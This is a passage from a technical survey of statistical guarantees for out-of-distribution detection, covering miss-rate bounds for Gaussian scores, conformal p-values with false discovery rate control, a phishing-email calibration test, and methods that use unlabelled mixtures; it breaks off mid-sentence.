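Markov's inequality is the simplest way to turn Theorem 1 into a bound on misses. For a score that is never negative, the share of outliers scoring at least $t$ is at most their average score divided by $t$. Morteza and Li do not take this step. The miss rates below are new calculations in their model, for one class and a false-alarm rate of 5%. These calculations use the chi-squared distribution, the distribution of the sum of the squares of $d$ independent standard Gaussian values.

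Suppose there are two features and the outlier mean is 6 from the class mean.

1. The squared distance of an ID input from the class mean is above 5.99 in 5% of cases. The threshold on the score is therefore $e^{-5.99/2} = 0.05$.
2. Half the distance is 3. A share $e^{-4.5} = 0.0111$ of outliers lie at least 3 from their own mean, and the other part of the first bound has the same value. The average outlier score is therefore at most 0.0222.
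3. By Markov's inequality, the miss rate is at most 0.0222/0.05, or about 44%.
4. The exact average score is $\frac12 e^{-9} = 0.000062$. With this in place of the bound, Markov's inequality gives a miss rate of at most 0.12%.
5. The true miss rate is about 0.012%.

The bound in step 3 is valid but about 4,000 times too high. Most of the excess comes from the theorem, which overestimates the average score by a factor of 360. Markov's inequality adds another factor of about ten.

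### The same calculation with 512 features

With 512 features and a distance of 10, the first bound is useless. Half the distance is 5, but an outlier typically lies about 22.6 (the square root of 512) from its own mean. Practically no outlier is within 5 of that mean, so the bound is $1 + e^{-12.5}$, slightly more than 1, while the score of a single class can't exceed 1 anyway. With $k$ classes at this distance, the bound is slightly more than $k$, which is just as uninformative.

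Markov's inequality gives no useful bound on the miss rate, even with the exact average outlier score. That average is about $10^{-88}$, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is about $10^{-123}$. The bound is the ratio of the two, about $10^{35}$, which is uninformative because a miss rate cannot exceed 1.

The average score is so far above the threshold because extremely rare outliers dominate it. The squared distance of an outlier from the class mean averages 612, and the detector accepts inputs with squared distances up to 566. The outliers that contribute most to the average score have squared distances near 281. Fewer than one outlier in $10^{26}$ comes that close, but the score rises exponentially as the squared distance falls, so those few outweigh all the others. A small average score is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a low miss rate.

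A direct calculation gives the miss rate itself. The squared distance of an outlier from the class mean follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which is like the ordinary one except that the Gaussian values have non-zero means. These are the results for a distance of 10.

| Features | Detector accepts squared distances up to | Average for outliers | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 102 | $10^{-14}$ |
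| 100 | 124 | 200 | 0.02% |
| 512 | 566 | 612 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1,075 | 1,100 | 31% |

A normal approximation would give 0.1% instead of 0.02% in the second row, because it is inaccurate that far into the tail. If the distance stays fixed while features are added, the miss rate approaches 95%, the rate for a detector that flags 5% of inputs at random. To keep the miss rate constant, the distance must grow roughly as the fourth root of the number of features. For example, a 5% miss rate requires a distance of 10.8 with 512 features and about 21 with sixteen times as many.

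### Bounds that work in high dimensions

A team that wants a formula instead of a numerical calculation can apply Markov's inequality to a power of the score. A power below 1 makes the rare high scores count for less. For a power $s$, threshold $t$ and distance $r$, the result is

$$\text{miss rate} \le t^{-s}\,(1+s)^{-d/2}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{s\,r^2}{2(1+s)}\Big).$$

Statisticians call this a Chernoff bound when the power is chosen to minimize it. *Concentration of posterior probabilities and normalized L0 criteria* (2018) gives the same bound in different notation, with a formula for the best power. Its lemma assumes a threshold on the squared distance below $r^2$, which does not hold here, but the main inequality does not need this condition. With 512 features and a distance of 10, the best power is about 0.07 and the bound is 45%, which is four times the true miss rate but still usable.

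Two standard inequalities give a condition that a user can check with a calculator. *Multidimensional two-component Gaussian mixtures detection* (2015) takes one from Laurent and Massart, which limits the threshold, and one from Birgé, which limits the share of outliers below it. Together they imply that a detector with false-alarm rate $a$ has a miss rate of at most $b$ if

$$r^2 \ge 2\ln\tfrac1a + 2\sqrt{d\ln\tfrac1a} + 2\sqrt{(d+2r^2)\ln\tfrac1b}.$$

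The next table gives the distance each method needs to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, with one class, 512 features and a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Method | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Theorem 1 with Markov's inequality | 82 |
| Exact average score with Markov's inequality | 20.8 |
| The two standard inequalities | 13.7 |
| Markov's inequality on the best power of the score | 12.1 |
| Exact miss rate | 10.8 |

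Theorem 1 can therefore certify a detector only when the outliers are nearly eight times as far away as they need to be. All five methods also require knowing how far away the outliers are, which a team cannot estimate without examples of them.

### The price of not knowing the outlier mean

A detector that knows $\mu_{\text{out}}$ can do much better by thresholding the optimal score, the ratio of the ID density to the OOD density. With one class and equal covariances, this amounts to thresholding how far an input lies along the line from the class mean to the outlier mean. This position has a standard Gaussian distribution for ID inputs and the same distribution shifted by $r$ for outliers. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags positions above 1.645, so its miss rate is $\Phi(1.645 - r)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian value is below $z$.

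At a distance of 10, the best detector's miss rate is $3 \times 10^{-17}$ in any number of dimensions, compared with 11% for GEM with 512 features. A distance of 3.3 is enough for the best detector to reach a miss rate of 5%. In the simulated arrangement with 100 classes, its miss rate at a distance of 10 is at most $3 \times 10^{-15}$, while GEM misses more than half of the outliers.

The difference is due to information about the outliers that GEM lacks, and no other score could remove it without that information. Suppose the outlier mean is at distance 10 from the class mean in a random direction, and only the distance is available to the detector. The density ratio then depends only on an input's distance from the class mean, so the best detector thresholds the input's distance, as GEM does with one class. Its miss rate is 11%. Any other detector with a 5% false alarm rate must miss at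 least 11% of outliers on average over directions, and therefore at least 11% for some direction.

Long before OOD detection, statisticians studied this problem as the detection of an unknown signal in Gaussian noise. *Non Asymptotic Minimax Rates of Testing in Signal Detection* (Baraud, 2000) proved that no test can reliably detect every signal of a given length unless the squared length is at least of order $\sqrt d$, and that the chi-squared test achieves this order. With 512 features and both error rates at 5%, Baraud's lower bound is a distance of 6.2, while the argument from random directions gives the exact value of 10.8.

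Observing several inputs from the same source lowers the required distance, but that distance still depends on the dimension. According to *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022), detecting a shift of length $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\sqrt d/\epsilon^2$ inputs, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ if the direction were known. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-dimensional Gaussians* (2016) proves the lower bound the same way, by drawing the unknown mean at random.

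Partial knowledge of the outliers makes them much easier to detect. If a team knows that outliers shift only 10 particular features out of 512, it can compute the score from those 10 alone, which reduces the distance needed for a 5% miss rate from 10.8 to 4.9. Baraud also covers the case in which only a few features shift and nobody knows which. The squared distance needed is then of the order of the number of shifted features times the logarithm of the total number of features, $d$, provided the number of shifted features is well below $\sqrt d$.

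### Outliers with a different spread

All these miss rates hold only if the outliers have the same covariance as the ID classes. GEM accepts almost all outliers with half the standard deviation of the ID classes, as in the earlier 512-feature example, even when their mean is a distance of 10 from the class mean. Theorem 1 does not cover this case.

*ATOM* (2020), an earlier paper that Li co-wrote, instead assumes that the ID data come from one Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The outliers can have any distribution that puts at most a small probability $\epsilon_\tau$ within a radius $\tau$ of the ID mean. The paper also allows adversarial perturbations, but without them the radius is $\sigma(\sqrt d + \gamma)$ for a chosen margin $\gamma$. The analysis concerns the worst miss rate over all such outlier distributions, which is the error that a user cares about.

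Under the assumption, however, at most a share $\epsilon_\tau$ of outliers lies inside the ball of radius $\tau$, so if the ID mean and $\sigma$ are known, a detector that accepts this ball misses at most that share. With 512 features, $\sigma = 1$ and a margin of 1.16, this is the same detector as one-class GEM with 5% false alarms. The Gaussian outliers at distance 10 satisfy the assumption only if $\epsilon_\tau$ is at least 11%, the miss rate calculated above.

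## Setting the threshold for a guaranteed false-alarm rate

Conformal inference can limit the false-alarm rate of GEM, or of any other score, without assuming that the features are Gaussian. It requires only a calibration set, and it ranks each new score among the calibration scores.

### The conformal p-value

1. Train the classifier and fix the score $s$. As before, a higher score means more like the training data.
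2. Compute the scores of the $n$ held-out ID examples $X_1, \dots, X_n$ in the calibration set.
3. For a new input $x$, count the calibration scores at or below $s(x)$ and compute the conformal p-value
$$p(x) = \frac{1 + |\{i : s(X_i) \le s(x)\}|}{n+1}.$$
4. Flag the input if $p(x) \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit on the false-alarm rate.

With 1,000 calibration photographs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the detector flags an input if at most 49 of the photographs score as low as the input or lower. A p-value of 0.03 means about 3% of the photographs look at least as unusual as the input. The p-value is not the probability that the input is ID, which also depends on how common outliers are.

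The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the new input is an inlier and no two scores are equal. The calibration examples and the new input are exchangeable, and the same fixed function scores them all, so the $n+1$ scores are exchangeable too. Counted from the lowest, the rank of the new score is therefore equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$. The p-value is this rank divided by $n+1$, so

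$$P\big(p(x) \le \alpha\big) = \frac{\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\lfloor\cdot\rfloor$ means rounding down. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds with them.

The proof assumes nothing about the outliers and holds even for a useless score, so it does not bound the miss rate. In the earlier 512-feature example with less spread-out outliers, GEM meets the false-alarm guarantee but misses nearly all of the outliers. Bounding the miss rate requires further data, which the next section covers.

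The requirement to fix the score first is easy to violate. In *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026) train an image classifier with artificial outliers and use calibration scores to decide how far from the ID data to place these outliers. The network then adapts to the calibration examples, so they are no longer exchangeable with new inputs. Karzanov and Detyniecki therefore compute the p-values with a second calibration set that is not used in training. A team that uses its calibration set to choose between several scores needs a second set for the same reason.

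### The false-alarm rate for one calibration set

The proof averages over calibration sets, so it gives only a marginal guarantee. One team's actual false-alarm rate depends on where its threshold falls. In the example, the threshold is the 50th-lowest calibration score. If scores are continuous, the share of inliers below it follows the Beta(50, 951) distribution, as does the 50th-smallest of 1,000 random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The mean is 5.0% and the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. About 48% of teams would have a false-alarm rate above 5%, and about 2% would have one above 6.5%. For the same 5% target, the standard deviation is 2.1 points with 100 calibration examples and 0.2 points with 10,000.

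A team that wants its own false-alarm rate to stay within 5% can lower its threshold. If it flags only inputs that score below the 35th-lowest calibration score, its rate has a 0.9% chance of exceeding 5%. This gives the 99% guarantee described for the animal classifier in the first section. The average false-alarm rate falls to 3.5%, but the detector also catches fewer outliers.

Bates and colleagues extend this idea to all thresholds at once, so that a team can choose $\alpha$ after seeing the scores or pass the p-values to another procedure. They choose limits $b_1 \le \dots \le b_n$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the $i$-th smallest of $n$ uniform random numbers is at most $b_i$ for every $i$. They replace the p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set, the adjusted p-values keep the false-alarm rate at or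 below $\alpha$ for every $\alpha$.

The choice of limits matters most for the smallest p-values, because these lead to alarms. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard bound for distribution functions, adds 0.039 to every p-value, raising the smallest from 0.001 to 0.04. A generalized form of Simes's inequality raises the smallest only to 0.0046, and raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The Simes limits are looser for larger p-values, so Bates and colleagues also use simulation to construct limits that follow the Simes limits for the smallest p-values and are tighter elsewhere.

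### Testing many inputs at once

When outliers are rare, most alarms can be false even at a low false-alarm rate, as the X-ray example in the first section showed. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of inliers among the flagged inputs, with the share counted as zero if the detector flags nothing.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate for a batch of $m$ inputs. It sorts the p-values, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest is at most $\alpha k/m$, and flags the $k$ inputs with the smallest p-values. Suppose five inputs have p-values 0.01, 0.045, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The limits are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10. The third p-value is within its limit and the later ones are not, so the procedure flags the first three inputs, even though the second exceeds its own limit. A threshold $t$ flags at most about $mt$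 inliers, so if it flags $k$ inputs in total, the share of false discoveries is at most about $mt/k$. The procedure uses the largest threshold that keeps this estimate within $\alpha$.

Conformal p-values in a batch are not independent, because they all use the same calibration set. If that set contains few low scores, all the p-values tend to be too small. Bates and colleagues show that the p-values of two inliers have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$. They also prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the FDR, by showing that the p-values have a form of positive dependence covered by an older theorem of Benjamini and Yekutieli. FDR control can also be proved directly when the inputs are independent and no scores are tied.

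1. Pick one inlier in the batch. Hold fixed the scores of the other test inputs and the set of $n+1$ scores that belong to this inlier and the calibration examples, but not which of these scores is the inlier's. By exchangeability, the inlier's rank $r$ is equally likely to be any number from 1 to $n+1$, and its p-value is $r/(n+1)$.
2. Moving the inlier to a higher rank leaves lower scores in the calibration set. The other p-values then rise or stay the same, so the number of flagged inputs, $R(r)$, cannot increase with $r$.
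3. Let $r^*$ be the highest rank at which the procedure flags the inlier. Then $r^*/(n+1) \le \alpha R(r^*)/m$, and $R(r)$ is at least $R(r^*)$ at every lower rank.
4. When flagged, the inlier adds $1/R(r)$ to the share of false discoveries. Its average contribution is therefore at most $\frac{r^*}{n+1} \cdot \frac{1}{R(r^*)}$, which is at most $\alpha/m$.
5. Adding up the contributions of all $m_0$ inliers in the batch gives an FDR of at most $\alpha m_0/m$, which cannot exceed $\alpha$.

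The dependence does invalidate some other procedures, such as Fisher's test, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples and a nominal error rate of 5%, the test raises a false alarm for about 20.5% of large batches that contain no outliers.

The FDR guarantee again holds on average over calibration sets. Bates and colleagues measured how far individual sets depart from it on benchmark data. They used an isolation forest, a detector for tabular data, with at most 2,000 calibration examples and test sets that were 10% outliers. They set a target FDR of 20% and adjusted the p-values with $\delta = 0.1$. The table shows the 90th percentile of the FDR across calibration sets and the average share of outliers found.

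| Dataset | FDR, ordinary p-values | FDR, adjusted p-values | Outliers found, ordinary | Outliers found, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| ALOI | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The adjustment barely reduced the number of discoveries on Shuttle, where the score separated outliers well, but cut it by more than three-quarters on Digits. On ALOI, both versions met the target but found essentially no outliers.

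### How the calibration set limits discoveries

No conformal p-value can be smaller than $1/(n+1)$. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a detector with fewer than 19 calibration examples can therefore never flag anything. The limit is much stricter for batches, because the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can flag $k$ inputs only if

$$\frac{1}{n+1} \le \frac{\alpha k}{m}.$$

For 1,000 tests at $\alpha = 0.1$, an isolated discovery requires a p-value of at most 0.0001. This takes about 10,000 calibration examples, even if the outlier scores lower than every ID example. With the Simes adjustment at $\delta = 0.1$, it takes about 46,000.

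With only 1,000 calibration examples, the same procedure must flag at least ten inputs or none. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) calculates how this limits power, the expected share of outliers that the procedure finds. If the batch contains ten outliers, the procedure finds them all with a perfect score. If it contains five, power cannot exceed 3.1% with any score, because the procedure can flag them only when at least five inliers also have very small p-values. The limit depends only on $\alpha$ and the numbers of calibration examples, tests and outliers, so a team can compute it before training a detector.

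When the calibration set is large enough, power depends on how many outliers fall in the extreme low tail of the ID scores. The AUROC predicts power poorly because it averages over the whole range. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two scores that both had an AUROC of 0.9, using 1,000 calibration examples and batches of 1,000 inputs with 5% outliers. At $\alpha = 0.1$, they detected 49.5% of the outliers with one score and 0.02% with the other.

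The same pattern appeared in experiments on eight tabular datasets, each with three detectors, using batches of 100 inputs that included five outliers. With 100 calibration examples, no score could have power above 2.6%. With 2,000, the ceiling was 100%, but power stayed below 15% for 17 of the 24 dataset-detector combinations. One detector had an AUROC of 0.970 on the Pendigits data and found 4.2% of the outliers, while another had an AUROC of 0.867 on the Satellite data and found 33.5%. Across all 24 combinations, power had a rank correlation of 0.43 with AUROC and 0.92 with the share of outliers scoring below 99.5% of inliers. Measuring that share requires known outliers.

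Protecting against an unlucky calibration set greatly reduced power in these tests. With 2,000 calibration examples and ordinary p-values, the FDR exceeded its 10% target for 37% of calibration sets in the median combination. The Simes adjustment cut that share to at most 5% in every combination, but median power fell from 10.3% to 0.7%.

The decision about an input also depends on which other inputs share its batch. In a simulation with an AUROC of 0.99 and 2,500 calibration examples, the procedure detected a lone outlier 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25 and 44.7% in a batch of 250, although the outlier's p-value was the same. A team therefore has to define its batches before it sees the p-values.

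### Bounding the false discoveries in one batch

An FDR of 10% is an average over batches, so half the alarms in a single batch can still be false. The guarantee also requires the team to fix $\alpha$ in advance. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) removes both limitations by bounding the actual share of false alarms at every threshold simultaneously.

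Their method works because the joint distribution of the inliers' p-values depends only on the number of calibration examples and the number of inliers, provided that scores have no ties. Song and colleagues can therefore simulate it by using uniform random numbers as scores. From many simulated batches, they compute a curve $B(t)$ such that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of inliers with p-values at or below $t$ is at most $B(t)$ for every $t$ at once. If $B(t)$ is 20 and the detector flags 80 inputs at that threshold, at most 25% of the alarms are false. The number of inliers in a real batch is unknown, but using the full batch size is safe because assuming more inliers can only raise the count. They then tighten the bound by estimating an upper limit on the number of inliers from the p-values.

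In simulations with 1,000 calibration examples and 1,000 test inputs, 10% of them outliers, the bound held at all thresholds in 96 of 100 runs, against a target of 90%. Song and colleagues also imitated an analyst screening possible drugs, who raised $\alpha$ from 5% in five-point steps until the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected at least 5% of the candidates. The true share of false selections was above the analyst's final $\alpha$ but stayed below their bound. Because the bound covers every threshold, it can be loose at the one the team finally uses.

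### Scores that adapt to the test inputs

A batch of test inputs may show what the outliers look like, but a score fixed in advance can't use that information. A score can be trained on the batch if the training treats calibration examples and test inputs alike. Marandon and colleagues (2024) pool the two groups for training, without labels showing which group each input came from. Calibration examples and test inliers then remain exchangeable, so the FDR guarantee still holds. Liang and colleagues (2024) use known outliers to weight the p-values and to select among classifiers, also with FDR control.

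The problem is harder when outliers cluster by place, time or group, as unfamiliar animals might at one camera trap. The detector should then flag inputs from that camera more readily, but treating cameras differently breaks the exchangeability of the scores. In *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026) solve this by pairing each test input with an additional held-out inlier and dividing both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where outliers seem more common. If the test input is an inlier, both members of the pair are equally likely to have the lower weighted p-value.

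Among pairs whose lower value is at most $t$, let $A(t)$ be the number in which the test input is lower and $C(t)$ the number in which the held-out inlier is lower. By symmetry, about $C(t)$ of the $A(t)$ test inputs should be inliers. The method finds the largest $t$ for which $(1 + C(t))/A(t) \le \alpha$ and flags those $A(t)$ inputs. It controls the FDR for any weights that stay the same when the two members of a pair are swapped, so the weights can come from the test data. The method needs one extra inlier for each test input. Since the numerator is at least 1, if the method flags anything at $\alpha = 0.1$, it flags at least ten inputs, so it cannot report an isolated outlier, however much calibration data it has.

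### A test on email classifiers

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal thresholds on language models that screen emails. Legitimate emails were the inliers, and phishing and spam were the inputs to catch. One scorer was BERT, a small language model trained on 26,202 labelled emails. The other two were older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which were prompted for a probability of phishing. Unlike most OOD detectors, all three used information about the kind of input to catch. The conformal threshold was computed from 2,000 legitimate emails, and a comparison threshold was set in the usual way, on a labelled validation set. The target false-alarm rate was 1%, and the test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing and spam emails.

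| Scorer | Distinct scores | False alarms, validation threshold | False alarms, conformal | Misses, validation threshold | Misses, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 43.6% |

The conformal threshold met the target for all three scorers, but the comparison probably overstates its advantage. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to estimate a 1% rate to within about a quarter of a percentage point, so sampling error cannot explain Claude's 4.0% false-alarm rate. A more likely cause is that many emails shared the exact score at the threshold. The conformal p-value counts ties against raising an alarm, and a validation threshold that did the same might have performed about as well. The two methods differed little for BERT, which has finer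 scores. In a simulated inbox with 2% phishing, the conformal threshold reduced BERT's false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails.

These results also depend on the calibration and test emails coming from the same mixture of sources. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, its false-alarm rate reached 2.1% (see the section on drift).

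GPT-4o gave so few distinct scores that its threshold could only move in large steps, so its false-alarm rate fell far below the target and its miss rate rose to 43.6%. Averaging three randomized runs per email gave 105 distinct scores and reduced the miss rate to 26.8%, with 0.5% false alarms. Bista and colleagues recommend rejecting a scorer if its miss rate is too high at the target false-alarm rate, and they would not use single-run GPT-4o at a 1% target.

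## Bounding the miss rate with unlabelled or auxiliary data

A bound on the miss rate requires either a narrow assumption about outliers or data that contain some of them. A deployed system collects such data anyway. Users of the animal classifier upload a mixture of animal photographs and outliers, which carries information about the outliers even without labels.

The earlier impossibility proof with the tiny gap shows how much this information can help. In that proof, all the outliers lie at a single point $y$, which ID examples alone cannot reveal. If the algorithm also receives 1,000 unlabelled inputs drawn from a mixture with 10% outliers, about 100 of them are exactly $y$, so it is easy to find. More generally, the ID distribution, the mixture and the contamination rate together determine the outlier distribution.

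### Subtracting the clean scores from the mixture

Liu and colleagues turned this fact into a guarantee in their 2018 work on open category detection. Their method needs a score, a clean set of ID examples, an unlabelled mixture and the contamination rate, which is again called $\alpha$ here. For a threshold $t$, let $A_{\text{in}}(t)$, $A_{\text{out}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{mix}}(t)$ be the shares of ID inputs, outliers and mixture inputs that score below $t$, so that the detector flags them. Then

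$$A_{\text{mix}} = (1-\alpha)A_{\text{in}} + \alpha A_{\text{out}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad A_{\text{out}} = \frac{A_{\text{mix}} - (1-\alpha)A_{\text{in}}}{\alpha}.$$

The share of outliers caught, $A_{\text{out}}$, is one minus the miss rate. A team can estimate $A_{\text{out}}$ without labelled outliers, because the clean set gives $A_{\text{in}}$ and the mixture gives $A_{\text{mix}}$.

Suppose 10% of uploads are outliers, and a threshold flags 5% of clean photographs and 14% of all uploads. Out of 1,000 uploads, the detector flags 140. About 45 of these are false alarms, which is 5% of the 900 clean photographs. The other 95 or so must be outliers, so the detector catches about 95% of the 100 outliers.

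Dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies measurement errors. If the detector actually flags 13% of uploads instead of the measured 14%, it catches only 85% of outliers. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate measured on the mixture therefore moves the estimate by ten points, and the same error on the clean set moves it by nine.

The algorithm has three steps.

1. Compute the scores of both sets. The clean examples must not be ones that were used to fit the score.
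2. Treat every observed score as a possible threshold and estimate $A_{\text{out}}$ for each.
3. Choose the lowest threshold at which the estimate is at least $1-q$, for example 95%. The lowest one raises the fewest false alarms.

Sampling noise can make the estimate fall as the threshold rises, or push it outside the range 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues corrected the estimate to make it a proper distribution function, but this did not help. In one simulation with 10,000 examples in each set and 10% contamination, the correction raised the false-alarm rate from 2.7% to 19.2%.

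### How many examples the guarantee needs

The theorem assumes that both sets contain $n$ independent draws, that scores have no ties, and that future outliers come from the same distribution as the outliers in the mixture. Both sets must also be large enough:

$$n > \frac{(2-\alpha)^2}{2\,\alpha^2\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen threshold then catches at least a fraction $1-q-\epsilon$ of future outliers. This guarantee still holds if the contamination rate changes after the team sets the threshold. The theorem does not bound the false alarm rate.

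The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality from the previous section, which limits the error in a measured share at all thresholds at once. If the errors in $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{mix}}$ are both at most $\alpha\epsilon/(2-\alpha)$, the error in $A_{\text{out}}$ is at most $\epsilon$. With 10% contamination and $\epsilon = 0.05$, both shares must be accurate to within 0.26 percentage points.

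The next table compares the theorem with a simulation. The second column gives the number of examples each set needs to guarantee catching 90% of outliers, with $q = \epsilon = \delta = 0.05$. The other columns are averages over 100 simulated runs in which the target was to catch 95%. ID inputs had nine independent Gaussian features, and each outlier had three or four of these shifted by three standard deviations. The score came from an isolation forest.

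| Contamination rate | Examples required by the theorem | Outliers caught, 1,000 examples | Outliers caught, 10,000 examples | False alarms, 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35 million | 88.4% | 91.8% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 1.3 million | 92.3% | 94.5% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 315,000 | 93.4% | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 71,000 | 94.9% | 94.9% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 7,900 | 95.1% | 95.0% | 1.4% |

The theorem requires far more data than the method needed in these simulations. With 10,000 examples and 10% contamination, the method caught at least 92% of outliers in 95 of the 100 runs. The theorem would require about 860,000 examples to guarantee that result.

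On real data, the number of false alarms that come with the guarantee depends on the quality of the score. Liu and colleagues used the handwritten digits 1, 3 and 7 as ID data and the other digits as outliers. At 20% contamination, their method caught 96.6% of outliers but flagged 36% of ID inputs. With 200 classes of small photographs as ID data, 800 other classes as outliers and the maximum softmax probability as the score, it caught 94.2% of outliers but flagged 67% of ID inputs.

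### The contamination rate

Few teams know the contamination rate $\alpha$ exactly. Liu and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when an upper bound $\alpha'$ replaces $\alpha$ in the algorithm and in the sample size, provided the score flags at least as large a share of outliers as of ID inputs at every threshold. The formula can be written as $A_{\text{out}} = A_{\text{in}} + (A_{\text{mix}} - A_{\text{in}})/\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ lowers the estimated share of outliers caught. The algorithm then raises the threshold and catches more outliers than it needs to. Underestimating $\alpha$ has the opposite effect and invalidates the guarantee.

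The upper limit has to be very close to the true rate. Suppose the score separates outliers perfectly, 10% of the mixture are outliers and the team sets the limit at 11%. At the threshold that catches every outlier with no false alarms, the estimated catch is 10/11, or 91%. To reach an estimate of 95%, the algorithm must raise the threshold until it flags 45% of ID inputs. Even with unlimited data and a perfect score, false alarms are unavoidable once the limit exceeds $\alpha/(1-q)$, which is 10.5% here. In the experiments, overestimating the rate by at most one percentage point raised the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points and the share of outliers caught by only 1 to 5 points.

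The clean set and the mixture provide a lower limit on the contamination rate. The detector cannot catch more than 100% of outliers, so $\alpha$ is at least $(A_{\text{mix}} - A_{\text{in}})/(1 - A_{\text{in}})$, or 9.5% in the upload example. They provide no upper limit, because any number of further outliers might score exactly like ID inputs. Liu and colleagues leave finding a guaranteed upper limit as an open problem. For now, they suggest relying on domain knowledge, earlier data or an inspection of some of the inputs.

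If the true contamination rate is 10%, a team has to inspect and label about 8,800 inputs to get an upper limit of 10.5% with 95% confidence. About 880 of those inputs would be outliers, and the team could use them to bound the miss rate without the subtraction, because the conformal argument from the previous section also works with the roles of ID inputs and outliers exchanged. For example, if a detector accepts an input only when it scores higher than all of 19 labelled outliers, its miss rate is at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of 19. The subtraction method is therefore most useful when the contamination rate is known from another source, such as earlier surveys of the same streams in the insect application.

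The method also assumes that the ID inputs in the mixture resemble the clean set. Suppose a new camera raises the false-alarm rate on uploaded photographs from 5% to 6%, and the detector still flags 14% of uploads. The detector now catches only 86% of outliers, but the formula still gives 95% because it counts the extra false alarms as detected outliers.

### Training a detector on the mixture

Subtraction sets the threshold of an existing score. *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes SAL ("Separate And Learn"), which uses the mixture to train a new detector and does not require the contamination rate. SAL relies on the gradient of the loss on each example, a vector with one entry per network parameter that describes how the loss would change if the parameters changed slightly. After training, the gradients on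 ID examples average out to nearly zero.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data, then average the gradients of its loss over these data. This average is the reference gradient.
2. For each mixture input, treat the classifier's predicted label as correct, compute the gradient and subtract the reference gradient.
3. Collect these vectors in a matrix and find its top singular vector $v$. This is the direction, of length one, along which the squared projections of the vectors have the largest sum.
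4. Give each mixture input a filtering score $\tau$, the squared projection of its vector onto $v$. A higher $\tau$ suggests an outlier, the reverse of the detection scores above.
5. Choose a cutoff $T$, for example so that 95% of the labelled ID examples fall below it. The mixture inputs above $T$ are the candidate outliers.
6. Train a binary classifier to separate the labelled ID data from the candidate outliers. This classifier is the detector.

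The filter works if outliers have large gradients that point in similar directions. These gradients then determine $v$ even when outliers are a small minority of the mixture.

Du and colleagues illustrate the filter in two simulations, each with three Gaussian classes in two dimensions. The outliers surround the classes in the first simulation and form a separate cluster in the second. They report that ID inputs made up 8.4% of the candidate outliers in the first and 6.4% in the second. These figures do not measure how many outliers the filter missed.

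### What SAL's theorems state

The paper's appendices give the theorems' conditions in full. Let $R^*$ be the lowest ID risk that any allowed parameter setting achieves, $d$ the number of parameters, $n$ the number of labelled ID examples and $m$ the size of the mixture.

- The parameters stay within a bounded region, and the loss is never negative.
- The loss is $\beta$-smooth, which means that moving the parameters by a distance $s$ changes the gradient by at most $\beta s$.
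- The predicted label has the lowest loss of all labels.
- The mixture differs from the ID data by a discrepancy $\zeta$. For every parameter setting with an ID risk of at most $\gamma$, a value above $R^*$, the average gradients on the two distributions differ by more than $\zeta$ in length.
- The discrepancy is large compared with the ID risk, so that $\Delta = (1-\eta)^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta R^*$ is positive for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1.
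- There are enough data, with $n$ at least of order $d/(\eta^2\Delta) + d/(\gamma - R^*)^2$ and $m$ at least of order $d/(\eta^2\zeta^2)$.

Theorem 1 bounds both errors of the filter with probability at least 90%. The share of the mixture's ID inputs that it wrongly selects is at most

$$\frac{8\beta R^*}{T} + O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac dn}\right) + O\!\left(\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-\alpha)m}}\right).$$

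The share of outliers that it leaves behind is at most $\delta(T)$ plus terms that also shrink as $n$ and $m$ grow, where

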